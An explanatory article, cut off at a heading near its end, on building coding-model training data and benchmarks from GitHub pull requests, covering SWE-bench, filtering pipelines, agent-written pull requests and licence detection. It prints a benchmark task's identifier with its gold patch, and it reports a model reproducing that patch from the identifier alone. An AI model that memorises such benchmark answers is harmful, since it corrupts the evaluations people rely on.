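# Training coding models on scraped pull requests: benchmark contamination, licensing and the dominance of large projects

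## Pull requests and how models are trained on them

A pull request is a proposed change to the code of a software project. The developer describes the change and lists the lines it adds and removes. The project's maintainers then comment, ask for corrections, and accept or reject it. Many public projects do this on GitHub, a website that hosts code, where anyone can read the exchange.

Companies and researchers who build coding models (language models that write and repair software) collect pull requests by the million. A pull request often pairs a plain-language description of a problem with the edit that fixed it, while finished code shows only the end result. Producing the edit from the description is close to the job people now give these models. The best-known tests of this ability are also built from pull requests.

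### One small pull request

Django is a framework for building websites in Python. Its code lives in a repository: the stored files of the project together with the full history of changes to them. One file, `validators.py`, contains the rule for acceptable usernames, written as a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The square brackets list the permitted characters, the plus sign means one or more of them, and `^` and `$` are meant to tie the pattern to the beginning and end of the name. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of a text, so a username followed by a line break would pass. This kind of report is called an issue. Grosse also proposed starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z` to fix the problem.

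Another contributor, Ryan Schave, took the issue on. Someone without the right to change a project's repository normally begins by making a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. They edit the files there and open a pull request asking the project to adopt the edit. Each saved step in a repository's history is a commit, and the base commit is the one from which the edit starts. The diff lists the changes relative to that state:

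```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

In the diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. Django has one validator for ASCII usernames and one for Unicode usernames, and the entire fix is to make the same replacement in both.

It is not quite what Grosse had asked for, because the patch changed during review. A reviewer noticed that the tests (small programs that run the code and check the outcome) did not cover a newline at the start of a name. The patch's author found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this configuration and went back to `^`, keeping only the `\Z`. The maintainers merged the pull request, making the change part of the project, and closed the issue as fixed. Django's published source code has the corrected pattern in both validators. A later copy of the test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, includes a name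 ending in a newline among those that each validator must refuse.

### From pull request to test item

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models, from records of this kind. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including Django, and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of the change. They dropped any pull request that hit installation or runtime errors or had no test that went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 pull requests, about one in forty.

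The username fix is one of the tasks that remained, with the identifier django__django-11099. A model receives the issue text and the repository at the base commit, and must return a patch, which is an edit in the form of a diff. It does not receive the tests, the review comments or the human-written fix, which benchmark builders call the gold patch. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) represents a task as an issue *I*, a repository state *R*, a gold patch *X\** and a set of reference tests *T\**.

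The benchmark software grades the model's patch automatically by applying it to *R* and running two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. In this example, they would include the check that the validator rejects a name ending in a newline. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the gold patch is applied, and are used to detect whether the model's patch breaks other behavior. The model resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

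The wording of the patch does not affect this. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes how an agent, a model that can open files and run commands over many steps, handled the same bug. The agent changed the same two lines but used `\A` and `\Z`, as Grosse had proposed. Its pattern accepts and rejects exactly the same names as the gold patch, so the tests cannot distinguish the two patches. A model given only the issue text also could not know about the review exchange that restored the `^`.

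Most tasks are bigger than this one. The average gold patch in SWE-bench edits 32.8 lines, in codebases that average 438,000 lines. Larger changes leave more room for the tests to require something the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a parameter that the code ignores. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers settled on in the pull request's discussion, so a model would have to guess that wording.

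SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's attempt to remove such tasks. It hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They rated the vagueness of the issue and the unfairness of the tests from 0 to 3, and OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings. It discarded every task rated 2 or more on either point, and any with another major flaw. That removed 68.3% of the sample and left roughly 540 tasks. OpenAI chose the final 500 from these by taking as many of the longer tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random.

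The screening was strict but still missed many flawed tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of the company's models did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The rate for the whole set must be lower because the sample was selected this way, but the flaws show that a failed task does not always mean a wrong patch.

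### Training on the text

The easiest way to train a model on pull requests is to use them as plain text in mid-training, when developers continue training a general base model on a large specialised corpus before any fine-tuning. Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in the text. Developers don't have to install the project or run any tests.

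The layout of the text matters, however. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, describes a layout that presents each pull request as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The user's opening part contains the changed files, some related unchanged files, and the issue. The assistant's part contains the pull request's description and the first commits. Later comments go to the user's side and later commits to the assistant's. If the pull request mentions no issue, its description moves to the user's side and the model learns to write code from it.

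Only the assistant's part counts towards the training objective. If *m* is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's, the quantity to minimise is

*L* = −Σₜ *m*ₜ · log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. On the username fix, the model would have to predict the description and the two-line edit, and would read the rest of `validators.py` without having to reproduce it. One of the reasons Wei and colleagues give for this masking concerns large projects. Pull requests from the same repository carry the same files over and over, and a model that had to predict them would spend much of its training on repetition. After mid-training of this kind, a small model with 8 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama family, resolved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

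Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, built a public corpus, Clean-PR, for the same purpose. They replaced diffs with Search/Replace blocks, which each contain a passage to find in the file and its replacement. Language models tend to get the exact line numbers in a diff wrong. Search/Replace blocks avoid line numbers, but the search passage must be unique. In the username fix, the faulty line occurs twice in `validators.py`, so each block has to include a neighbouring line, such as the one naming the validator. Zhu and colleagues applied every set of blocks to the old code and discarded any example that did not reproduce the new code exactly. They also added the text of linked issues, because developers often write little more than "Fixes #123".

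Their model, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, resolved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Training on pull-request text accounts for only part of this gain, because a second training stage used worked solutions to executable tasks.

### Training on tasks that run

An executable task is a pull request rebuilt so that a machine can check new attempts at it. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the SWE-bench method of building these tasks. Its pipeline split each pull request into a test patch, with the changes to test files, and a solution patch, with everything else. It then installed the project in an isolated container and ran the tests from the test patch with and without the solution patch. A task qualified if at least one test failed without the solution, and if adding the solution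 made every failing test pass and left every passing test still passing.

Many candidate tasks are lost at the installation step. Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model read each project's documentation and write installation instructions, which produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. They began with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, had about 153,400 candidates after the first filters, and finished with 21,336 tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the approach to 20 languages and starts from 29.5 million pull requests in 145,000 repositories. A single setup attempt succeeds for only about 20% of repositories in that dataset. Requiring both tests and a linked issue shrinks the pool by nearly a factor of ten. Executable tasks therefore over-represent well-organized projects that routinely include tests and are easy to install.

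Faulty tasks do more harm in training than in a benchmark because they penalise a model for correct work. Badertdinov and colleagues could not have humans read 21,000 tasks, so they labelled them with a model trained on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified. These labels are a weak substitute for human review. On 413 held-out examples, the labelling model judged the correctness of the tests with 67% accuracy, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Its accuracy on the clarity of the issue was 79%, no better than always giving the more common answer.

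Once a task runs, an agent can attempt it, and the record of its steps is called a trajectory. In the run on the username bug, the agent inspected the validator file, recognised the problem with `$`, edited lines 10 and 20, wrote a short script to confirm that both validators now rejected a trailing newline, and submitted the change. It also left behind three new test files. Developers can train a model on trajectories by fine-tuning it to imitate successful ones, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded when the tests pass.

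Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, took the first approach on a large scale. Their system, Scale-SWE, turned 6 million pull requests from 5,200 repositories into 100,000 executable tasks. Many of those projects lacked adequate tests or usable descriptions, so agents wrote the missing tests and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the problem statements. DeepSeek-V3.2 then worked on 25,000 of the tasks, and the team kept 71,498 of its trajectories. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 64%, although one passage of the paper gives 60%. The Qwen model was learning from a stronger model, so the gain reflects DeepSeek's ability as well as the pull requests.

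### Training against the gold patch

SWE-RL, the main method of Wei and colleagues, is also reinforcement learning, but it runs no tests. It compares the model's patch with the one the developers merged. The reward is

- −1 if the answer does not follow the required format;
- otherwise a similarity score between 0 and 1.

A standard Python tool, `difflib.SequenceMatcher`, computes the score as 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters in matching stretches and *T* is the combined length of the two texts.

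The username fix shows how this score can rank a wrong fix above a correct one. On the changed line alone, without its indentation, the gold version has 23 characters and the agent's `\A` version has 24. They have 22 matching characters, so the score is 44/47, or 0.94. A wrong fix could end the pattern in `\b`, the symbol for a word boundary, and would then accept even "jean marc", a name the ASCII test expects the validator to refuse. That line has 23 characters, 22 of which match the gold line, so it scores 44/46, or 0.96. SWE-RL scores whole patches, so the exact values would differ, but the weakness is real. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage a model from finding different solutions that work equally well.

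SWE-RL cloned 4.6 million repositories and combined them with GitHub's public event records from January 2015 to August 2024 to assemble 24 million merged pull requests. About 11 million remained after filtering. For reinforcement learning, it selected pull requests with at least one linked issue that described a bug, and gave the model the issue and the full contents of the relevant files. Training ran for 1,600 steps with 32 problems in each, so it used at most 51,200 problems, less than half a percent of the filtered collection.

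For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores every answer against the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. This explains the result of an experiment in which Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the gold patch and 0 for anything else in the right format. Exact matches almost never happened, and the average reward was still close to zero when training ended. If all 16 answers are in the right format and earn zero, none of them differs from the group's mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The graded score worked better because it gave more reward to answers that were closer to the gold patch.

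The trained model, with 70 billion parameters, resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified by generating 500 patches for each task and choosing among them with the help of tests. With a single attempt and the right files supplied, it repaired 34.8%, against 5.4% for the Llama model it started from. Much of that gap is due to formatting, since the original model produced a usable edit only 12.2% of the time. A fairer comparison is with a version that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on worked examples made from the same pull requests. That version repaired 29.6%, so training with the similarity reward did about five points better than fine-tuning on the examples.

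These results don't show which way of using pull requests is best, because the 31%, 41% and 64% come from different base models tested with different procedures.

### How much data there is

The datasets differ enormously in size, mostly depending on whether their tasks have to run. SWE-Gym, an early collection of executable training tasks, relied on manual setup and covers 11 repositories. In the table below, the figures for SWE-Gym come from Zhu and colleagues' survey of such datasets, and those for each other dataset come from the paper that introduced it. The last column is a plain average.

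| Dataset | Form | Repositories | Instances | Instances per repository |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench | executable, for testing | 12 | 2,294 | 191 |
| SWE-bench training set | issue and patch | 37 | 19,000 | 514 |
| SWE-Gym | executable | 11 | 2,438 | 222 |
| SWE-rebench | executable | 3,468 | 21,336 | 6 |
| Scale-SWE | executable | 5,200 | 100,000 | 19 |
| Clean-PR, training portion | text | 45,267 | 2,015,708 | 45 |

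Zhu and colleagues list SWE-rebench with 21,324 instances, twelve fewer than Badertdinov and colleagues' own figure. The difference is larger for Scale-SWE. Its public release on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has 20,181 tasks, about a fifth of the number in the paper. A later re-check removed 2,979 of them because their tests either failed even with the gold patch in place or passed with no patch at all. That leaves about 17,000 tasks for training.

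Training tasks and benchmark items both come from pull requests, often through the same pipeline. A record in Hugging Face's *SWE rebench V2* has the same parts as a SWE-bench item: a base commit, a patch, a test patch, a problem statement and lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Badertdinov and colleagues used one pipeline to produce both their training tasks and a benchmark of 294 tasks. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated the risk of contamination and drew their training set from 37 repositories that do not appear in their test set.

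Training on pull requests carries three risks. First, a model may train on the answers to its own test. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of the username task, the model reproduced the gold patch. Second, the code in a pull request is covered by its project's licence, and some licences set conditions on reuse that a training set can breach. Third, a few very active projects produce so many pull requests that, without a limit on how many are taken from each project, a model may learn those projects' habits instead of programming in general.

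## Filtering raw pull requests

Most scraped pull requests make poor training examples. Many come from bots that only raise version numbers, many change no program code, and about a quarter are never merged. Dataset builders filter these out, but every filter also changes the kind of programming the model can learn.

Two pipelines have filters that are documented in detail. The older one was built for StarCoder2, a family of coding models from BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) started with about 300 million pull requests and ended with 3.3 million. For the newer pipeline, Clean-PR, Zhu and colleagues cut 16.4 million pull requests to 3.05 million before applying size limits and sampling. Clean-PR uses many of StarCoder2's rules and makes several stricter.

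### Collecting the records

GitHub Archive is a public log of events on GitHub, such as opening a pull request or commenting on one. The events contain the discussion and the commit identifiers, but not the source files. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped the events by pull request, identified the base commit and the head commit (the last state of the proposed change), and fetched the files for both from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. They had no diffs, so they made their own by comparing files at the same path. A file that exists only in the base commit counts as a deletion and one that exists only in the head commit as an addition, so a renamed file appears as both.

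This gave them very wide coverage. Of the 300 million pull requests, 215 million were closed. These came from about 24 million repositories, an average of nine per repository. But the two archives do not always match. When Software Heritage lacked the files, there was nothing to compare, so they excluded the pull request.

Zhu and colleagues instead crawled GitHub directly and collected 8.6 terabytes from 274,000 repositories. That is about 60 pull requests per repository, so their data favoured active projects even before filtering. Wei and colleagues' SWE-RL combined the event log with cloned repositories.

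### Merged status, bots and wording

Both pipelines keep a pull request only if the project merged it or a reviewer approved it. For millions of changes in thousands of projects, the maintainers' decision is the only judgment of quality already in the data. It is a rough measure, because maintainers turn down good code when someone else has fixed the bug first, and they merge code that later breaks. StarCoder2 also drops pull requests whose base changed while they were open, because the original diff is then hard to reconstruct. It also removes pull requests from projects with a non-permissive licence such as the GPL, a step that a later section covers.

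Clean-PR next filters out bots. Developers were using automated accounts to update dependencies, the outside packages that a project relies on, long before language models. Clean-PR identifies these accounts by name, rejecting any username that begins or ends with "bot" or matches a list of terms such as `dependabot`, `renovate`, `github-actions` and `auto`. It also rejects pull requests on which only bots were active.

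Rules like these flag some human accounts and miss some bots. A developer called Talbot who uses their surname as a username would count as a bot. The pattern `bot$` matches names that end in "bot", so, read literally, it misses names ending in `[bot]`, a common form for automated accounts, because the last character is a bracket. The list of services still catches the best-known of these.

The wording rules catch some pull requests that the name rules miss. Both pipelines discard pull requests whose titles are shorter than 10 characters or contain "dependency", "depend" or "release". Clean-PR also excludes titles containing "bump", the usual verb for raising a version number. Both pipelines drop pull requests whose descriptions mention Qwiet, a sign of an automated security scan. The keyword rules would also remove a bug fix titled "Release database connection after timeout".

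Descriptions must have at least about 20 characters. In Clean-PR, Zhu and colleagues supplement descriptions such as "Fixes #123" with the linked issue, but that description has only ten characters, so it fails this test unless the issue's text counts towards the length.

StarCoder2 cuts long descriptions to their first 60 and last 20 lines, and then to 1,000 characters if they are still longer. It drops comments under 20 characters unless they belong to a code review, where a short remark can refer to a particular line. It also replaces usernames with numbered placeholders.

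### File types

StarCoder2 filters files mostly by length and character content. It removes files with more than 100,000 lines, an average line longer than 100 characters or any line longer than 1,000. It also removes files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters or digits, or more than a quarter are hexadecimal. Such files usually hold data or machine-generated code. StarCoder2 keeps JSON and YAML configuration files, but if they make up more than half of a pull request's text, it keeps only one in ten of them.

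Clean-PR is stricter and works by file extension:

1. It counts the changed files that belong to each of 12 programming languages and assigns the pull request to the language with the most. If there are none, as when a change only edits documentation, the pull request goes.
2. It checks every changed file against a list of extensions allowed for that language. One file outside the list removes the whole pull request.
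3. From the pull requests that pass, it keeps only the files in the main language.

As a side effect, the second step leaves few changes that span languages in the training data, although developers make such changes often. Python's list allows `.json`, `.html` and `.sh` files but not `.js` or `.c`, so the filter drops a fix that changes a Django page together with its JavaScript, or one that touches the C code inside a Python library.

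Clean-PR also keeps only pull requests that edit existing code in place. It rejects those where the old version of a file is empty, and those where the files in the diff don't match the files in the base commit one to one. This seems to remove most pull requests that create files, since a new file has no old version. StarCoder2 likewise leaves out the files that a pull request adds or deletes. A model trained on either corpus mostly learns to modify files, and learns much less about when a project needs a new one.

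### What Clean-PR removed

Zhu and colleagues counted how many of their 16,408,886 raw pull requests fell into each category of noise:

| Category | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---:|---:|
| No core source changes | 6,245,784 | 38.06% |
| Suspected bot activity | 4,112,501 | 25.10% |
| Not merged or approved | 4,016,574 | 24.50% |
| Empty old file or diff | 2,241,453 | 13.66% |
| Patch failed validation | 675,825 | 4.10% |
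| Kept | 3,050,939 | 18.59% |

The five kinds of noise add up to about 105% of the data, though Clean-PR removed only 81.4%, because the categories overlap. If a bot proposes a change to a configuration file and the maintainers ignore it, that pull request counts in each of the top three rows. The categories have 17.3 million entries for 13.4 million removed pull requests, so at least 3.9 million entries are repeats.

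For this reason, the table doesn't show how many pull requests would return if a dataset builder dropped any one rule. The four categories other than bots have 13.18 million entries, but the pipeline removed 13.36 million pull requests, so the bot rule caught at least 178,000 that no other rule did. Dropping it could bring back anywhere from 178,000 to 4.1 million, depending on how many another rule would remove anyway. Finding the actual number would require rerunning the pipeline without the bot rule.

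Zhu and colleagues reran their data through a copy of the whole StarCoder2 filter, which kept 6.04 million pull requests, or 36.8%, about twice as many as Clean-PR kept. This is a much better comparison than the one between the two headline figures, because StarCoder2's drop from 300 million to 3.3 million also includes the removal of pull requests that were still open and a limit on how many each repository contributes, discussed in a later section.

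### From diffs to search-and-replace blocks

The last 4.10% in the table failed Clean-PR's conversion of diffs into search-and-replace blocks. The conversion works on one file at a time:

1. Put the old file into a temporary repository and apply the original diff with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. If this fails, try again while ignoring differences in spacing. If it still fails, discard the pull request. Otherwise the result is the target file.
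2. Compare the old file with the target to find the edited lines. Join edits that are no more than one line apart.
3. For each edit, take the edited lines alone as the search passage. If the passage occurs more than once in the file, add the line below, then the line above, and so on until it occurs exactly once.
4. Pair each search passage with its replacement.
5. Apply the finished blocks to the old file by plain text replacement, without Git. Every search passage must occur exactly once, no two may overlap, and the result must equal the target file bit for bit. If any check fails, discard the pull request.

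The username fix from the previous section makes a good example, although Clean-PR itself leaves out Django and the other SWE-bench projects. Because the faulty line appears twice in the file, the search passage has to grow. The line below doesn't help, since both validators continue with `message = _(`, but the line above names the validator. The block for the ASCII validator comes out like this:

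```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
    message = _(
=======
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
    message = _(
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A second block does the same for the Unicode validator. Applying both blocks to the old file gives exactly the file that Django's maintainers merged, so the example would pass.

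The round-trip check in step 5 catches blocks that match the wrong place or lose a space, and it takes little compute because it doesn't run the code. It guarantees only that the blocks reproduce the developer's edit, including any bugs the edit introduced.

The format seems to matter a good deal. Zhu and colleagues trained the same base model on Clean-PR and on the StarCoder2-style data, using nearly equal numbers of tokens and the same fine-tuning afterwards. The Clean-PR model resolved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and the StarCoder2-style model resolved 20.4%. The base model resolved 17.6% when it was fine-tuned without any pull-request training.

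But the two datasets differ in format, in filtering and in whether they include linked issues, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filters alone contributed. A smaller experiment on the Python part of Clean-PR helps separate these factors. The full recipe scored 27.8%, compared with 24.4% when ordinary diffs replaced the search-and-replace blocks and 25.7% without the linked issues. If the two losses add up, a version with neither feature would score about 22.3%, only two points above the StarCoder2-style model, though with less than a quarter as many tokens. Zhu and colleagues did not train that version, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain came from how they presented the pull requests rather than which ones they discarded.

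### Size limits

Very large pull requests take a lot of compute to train on and are hard to learn from. Clean-PR's training portion includes only those that change at most five core files (source files in the main language). This limit removes 299,000 of the 3.05 million pull requests, just under 10%, but 36% of the tokens. The discarded pull requests average about 56,000 tokens each and the remaining ones about 11,000. In any file longer than 100,000 tokens, Clean-PR keeps only the edited passages with 20 lines on either side and marks the omissions.

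StarCoder2 got a similar result by counting characters. Lowering its limit from 1 million characters to 100,000 cut the volume of text from 194 gigabytes to 67, but reduced the number of pull requests only from 3.7 million to 3.3 million.

Large changes can require work that small ones don't. Renaming a function used throughout a project, or moving to a new version of a framework, means finding every affected place and keeping them all consistent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their five-file limit under-represents this kind of work. The gap will barely affect the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, because the gold patches there edit 1.2 files on average.

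### Requiring a working test environment

These filters are enough for a text corpus. For executable tasks, the project must also install and its tests must run, and this requirement removes far more pull requests than any rule about titles or file types.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-SWE*, started with 146,568 merged pull requests that each resolved an issue and changed test files, which are the usual filters. For each one, they returned the project to its base commit and ran a fixed set of installation commands. Installation failed for 84% of them, leaving 23,389. They then ran the tests and discarded another 13,220, mostly because no test went from failing to passing, which left 10,169 tasks.

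The 84% reflects both the projects and the setup. Zeng and colleagues gave every project the same environment, with Python 3.9 and a standard list of packages, so a project that needs a different Python version fails however good its code is. The number of tasks per year peaks in 2020, the year Python 3.9 came out. A fixed version would favour projects of that age, though other causes could produce the same peak.

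Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, lost very little at installation and still ended with less. They chose 3,971 Python repositories, drawing on the top projects in each category of Python's public package index, and favoured those with active maintenance and tests that run. They also built one environment for each repository and quarter of a year, and shared it among all the commits from those months. From merged pull requests they took 102,582 commit pairs, each consisting of the project just before the merge and just after it. They kept a pair only if at least one test went from failing to passing and none got worse:

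| Outcome | Share of commit pairs |
|---|---:|
| Setup failed | 2.5% |
| Tests failed to run properly | 20.8% |
| Tests ran but did not improve | 74.5% |
| Kept | 2.2% |

Filtering left 2,308 tasks from 311 repositories. More than nine in ten of the chosen projects contributed nothing. For example, none of the 294 candidate pairs from Black, a widely used Python code formatter, survived. One of them preserved a file's line endings during formatting, which is a real improvement for users, but the only test that ran on both the old and new versions gave the same result.

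These pipelines reject such changes because no existing test can confirm that they are good. Improvements to speed, readability or documentation rarely turn a failing test into a passing one, so they are scarce in executable data however common they are in developers' work. Zhao and colleagues recovered some of the lost pull requests by having agents write the missing tests, so the data depend on how well the agents understood each change.

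It isn't clear how strict the filter should be. Zeng and colleagues found that their model kept improving as they added training trajectories, up to the 8,209 they had, so discarding tasks gives up some improvement. Liang and colleagues argue for quality over quantity. They trained one small model on 400 trajectories from their own tasks and another on 400 from R2E-Gym, an earlier dataset, using the same stronger model to produce both sets. The first model resolved 8.2% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 7.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. The difference was five tasks on a separate 300-task version of the benchmark, and both differences are too small to settle the question.

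### Pull requests written by AI agents

Much automated work no longer comes from automated accounts, although the bot rules assume it does. According to GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported by EconoTimes in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), over 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. The September count was 110 million. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is higher.

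Scraped datasets may contain a smaller proportion of agent-written pull requests than GitHub's activity totals, which generally include private repositories that scrapers can't see. Amplifying's *Languages*, an online tracker, finds marks of an agent on 19.4% of pull requests across 32 programming languages, from 9% for Java to 30.6% for Swift. The proportion is lower still in established projects. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages and found declared AI involvement in 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. This figure counts commits rather than pull requests, and only those whose developers or tools disclosed the AI. Still, a dataset that draws on well-known projects probably has a smaller proportion of agent-written changes than GitHub as a whole.

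Usernames are a poor way to find pull requests written by coding agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) uses AIDev, a public dataset of 930,292 agent pull requests. Devin and GitHub's Copilot open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code open them from the account of the developer who started the agent, so filtering by username doesn't separate them from the developer's own work.

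The second group is now much larger. Amplifying counts about 90,500 pull requests by Claude Code on an average weekday, 28,200 by Codex and 10,600 by Cursor, but only 2,700 by Copilot's agent and 1,300 by Devin. If the agents still use accounts as Russo describes, about 93% of the pull requests in Amplifying's count come from agents that work under a human name. Clean-PR could also miss some of the rest, because an account named just "Copilot" matches none of its patterns.

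Some agents also add a line to the commit that names them as co-author, and a filter can search for it. But the developer can delete the line, and Amplifying reports that some agents that run in a developer's terminal leave no public mark. Writing style may also reveal an agent's involvement. In a Mastodon post, hrbrmstr (2026) quoted an analysis that sorted recent pull requests into eight groups by vocabulary. One group, with words typical of coding agents, first appeared in 2026 and soon made up 45% of the pull requests attributed to humans. That share doesn't measure how much code agents wrote, because many people let a model write the description of a change they made themselves.

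Agent-written pull requests also weaken the other filters. Requiring a pull request to be merged is useful because a merge implies that a maintainer looked at the change and accepted it. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Agent pull requests were also about three times as likely as human ones to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 pull requests by Copilot.

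Merged code from agents also needs more repair than human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same repositories and period. The odds that a later pull request had to fix the change were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. In most cases the same agent wrote the fix, so a dataset may well contain both the mistake and its correction without linking them.

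Length rules now favour machine-written text. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared developers before and after they began working with agents, with a control group from projects without agents, and linked the change to a 76.8% increase in the length of their pull-request descriptions. A 20-character minimum once removed careless submissions, but agents always pass it. The file limits have a slight opposite effect, since according to Rojas 87% of agent-started pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of the others.

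Agent and human pull requests can be quite similar in substance. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 agent and 1,130 human pull requests intended to improve performance. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the humans', but both groups used much the same techniques. The agents relied more on reasoning about the code and less on measuring its speed, but by the end of the study in June 2026 they were measuring about as often as the humans.

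None of these studies trained a model on agent-written pull requests, so they don't show whether such data does harm. Machine-written examples can be useful. Zeng and colleagues trained their model entirely on other models' solutions, and it resolved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified. But they kept only solutions that passed the tests, and a scraped pull request usually comes with no such check.

A cut-off date is the simplest protection against agent-written pull requests. StarCoder2's code dates from September 2023 and SWE-RL's event records stop in August 2024, before agents opened pull requests in large numbers. However, the model learns nothing from libraries and language versions released after the cut-off, and it misses more of them every year.

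## Finding out which licence covers a pull request

StarCoder2's filters drop pull requests under a non-permissive licence. To apply this rule, a dataset builder has to know each pull request's licence, which GitHub's event log usually doesn't record. A single repository can also contain files under several licences. Builders therefore rely on automatic detection, which makes mistakes.

### What each kind of licence requires

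A software licence is a text in which the copyright holder permits other people to use, change and pass on the code, usually under conditions. Public code falls into four broad groups:

| Kind | Examples | What someone who passes on a copy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
| Weak copyleft | LGPL, MPL, EPL | Share changes to the original files or library on the same terms |
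| Strong copyleft | GPL | Share the whole derived program, with its source code, on the same terms |
| No licence | – | Ask the copyright holder first |

A company can sell a product that contains MIT code and keep the rest of the source secret, as long as every copy includes the copyright and licence notice. If the product contains GPL code, the company has to offer customers the source of the whole program. This applies only when the company distributes the program, so a firm that changes a GPL tool only for its own use doesn't have to publish anything.

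*Cracks in The Stack* (2025) points out that code without a licence defaults to "all rights reserved", which explains the last row. This surprises many people, because anyone can read the code on GitHub. Dataset papers often call such code "unlicensed", which is easy to confuse with the Unlicense, a text authors use to give up nearly all their rights.

The next section covers whether training on code legally requires the copyright holder's permission. Builders have had to sort their data before that question is settled.

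### Detecting the licence

The best-documented procedure is the one Lozhkov and colleagues used for The Stack v2, the collection of source files behind StarCoder2:

1. Look up the repository's name in GitHub Archive and take the licence given there, if there is one.
2. If there is none, search the repository for files whose names suggest a licence, such as `LICENSE` or `MIT.txt`, and for files that may mention one, such as `README.md`.
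3. Run ScanCode, an open-source licence detector, on those files. It returns a standard identifier for each licence it recognises.
4. Assign the result to every file under the same path. A licence file at the top of the repository covers everything, and one in `src/lib/` covers only that folder.
5. Label each file permissive, non-permissive or unlicensed. The permissive list combines licences approved by the Blue Oak Council, which publishes ratings of permissive licences, with those that ScanCode classes as permissive or public domain.

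Step 1 failed for 96.93% of repositories because the event log didn't give their licence, though the later steps found many of the missing licences. Even so, much public code does seem to lack a licence. For *The Stack*, the first version of the dataset, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) combined the same log with a different detector and still found no licence for 81.91% of 137 million repositories. MIT covered 9.6% and Apache 2.0 covered 2.7%. Projects that attract many pull requests probably state a licence more often than the average repository, but these figures can't confirm it because they count every repository equally.

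A newer source could fill some of the gap in step 1. GitHub's *Accelerating researchers and developers building multilingual AI with a new open dataset* describes a table of more than 40 million public repositories, with each repository's licence and the date of the snapshot.

Several licence files can cover the same source file. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the 2026 successor, the pipeline merges all the licences that apply and calls a file permissive only if at least one of them is permissive and no non-permissive one conflicts with it. If an MIT project has a subfolder with its own GPL licence file, the pipeline drops the subfolder and keeps the rest. If a GPL project has an MIT subfolder, it drops everything, including the files that anyone may reuse under MIT. The rule is cautious, but it applies only to the licences that the scan finds.

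### Which licences each dataset keeps

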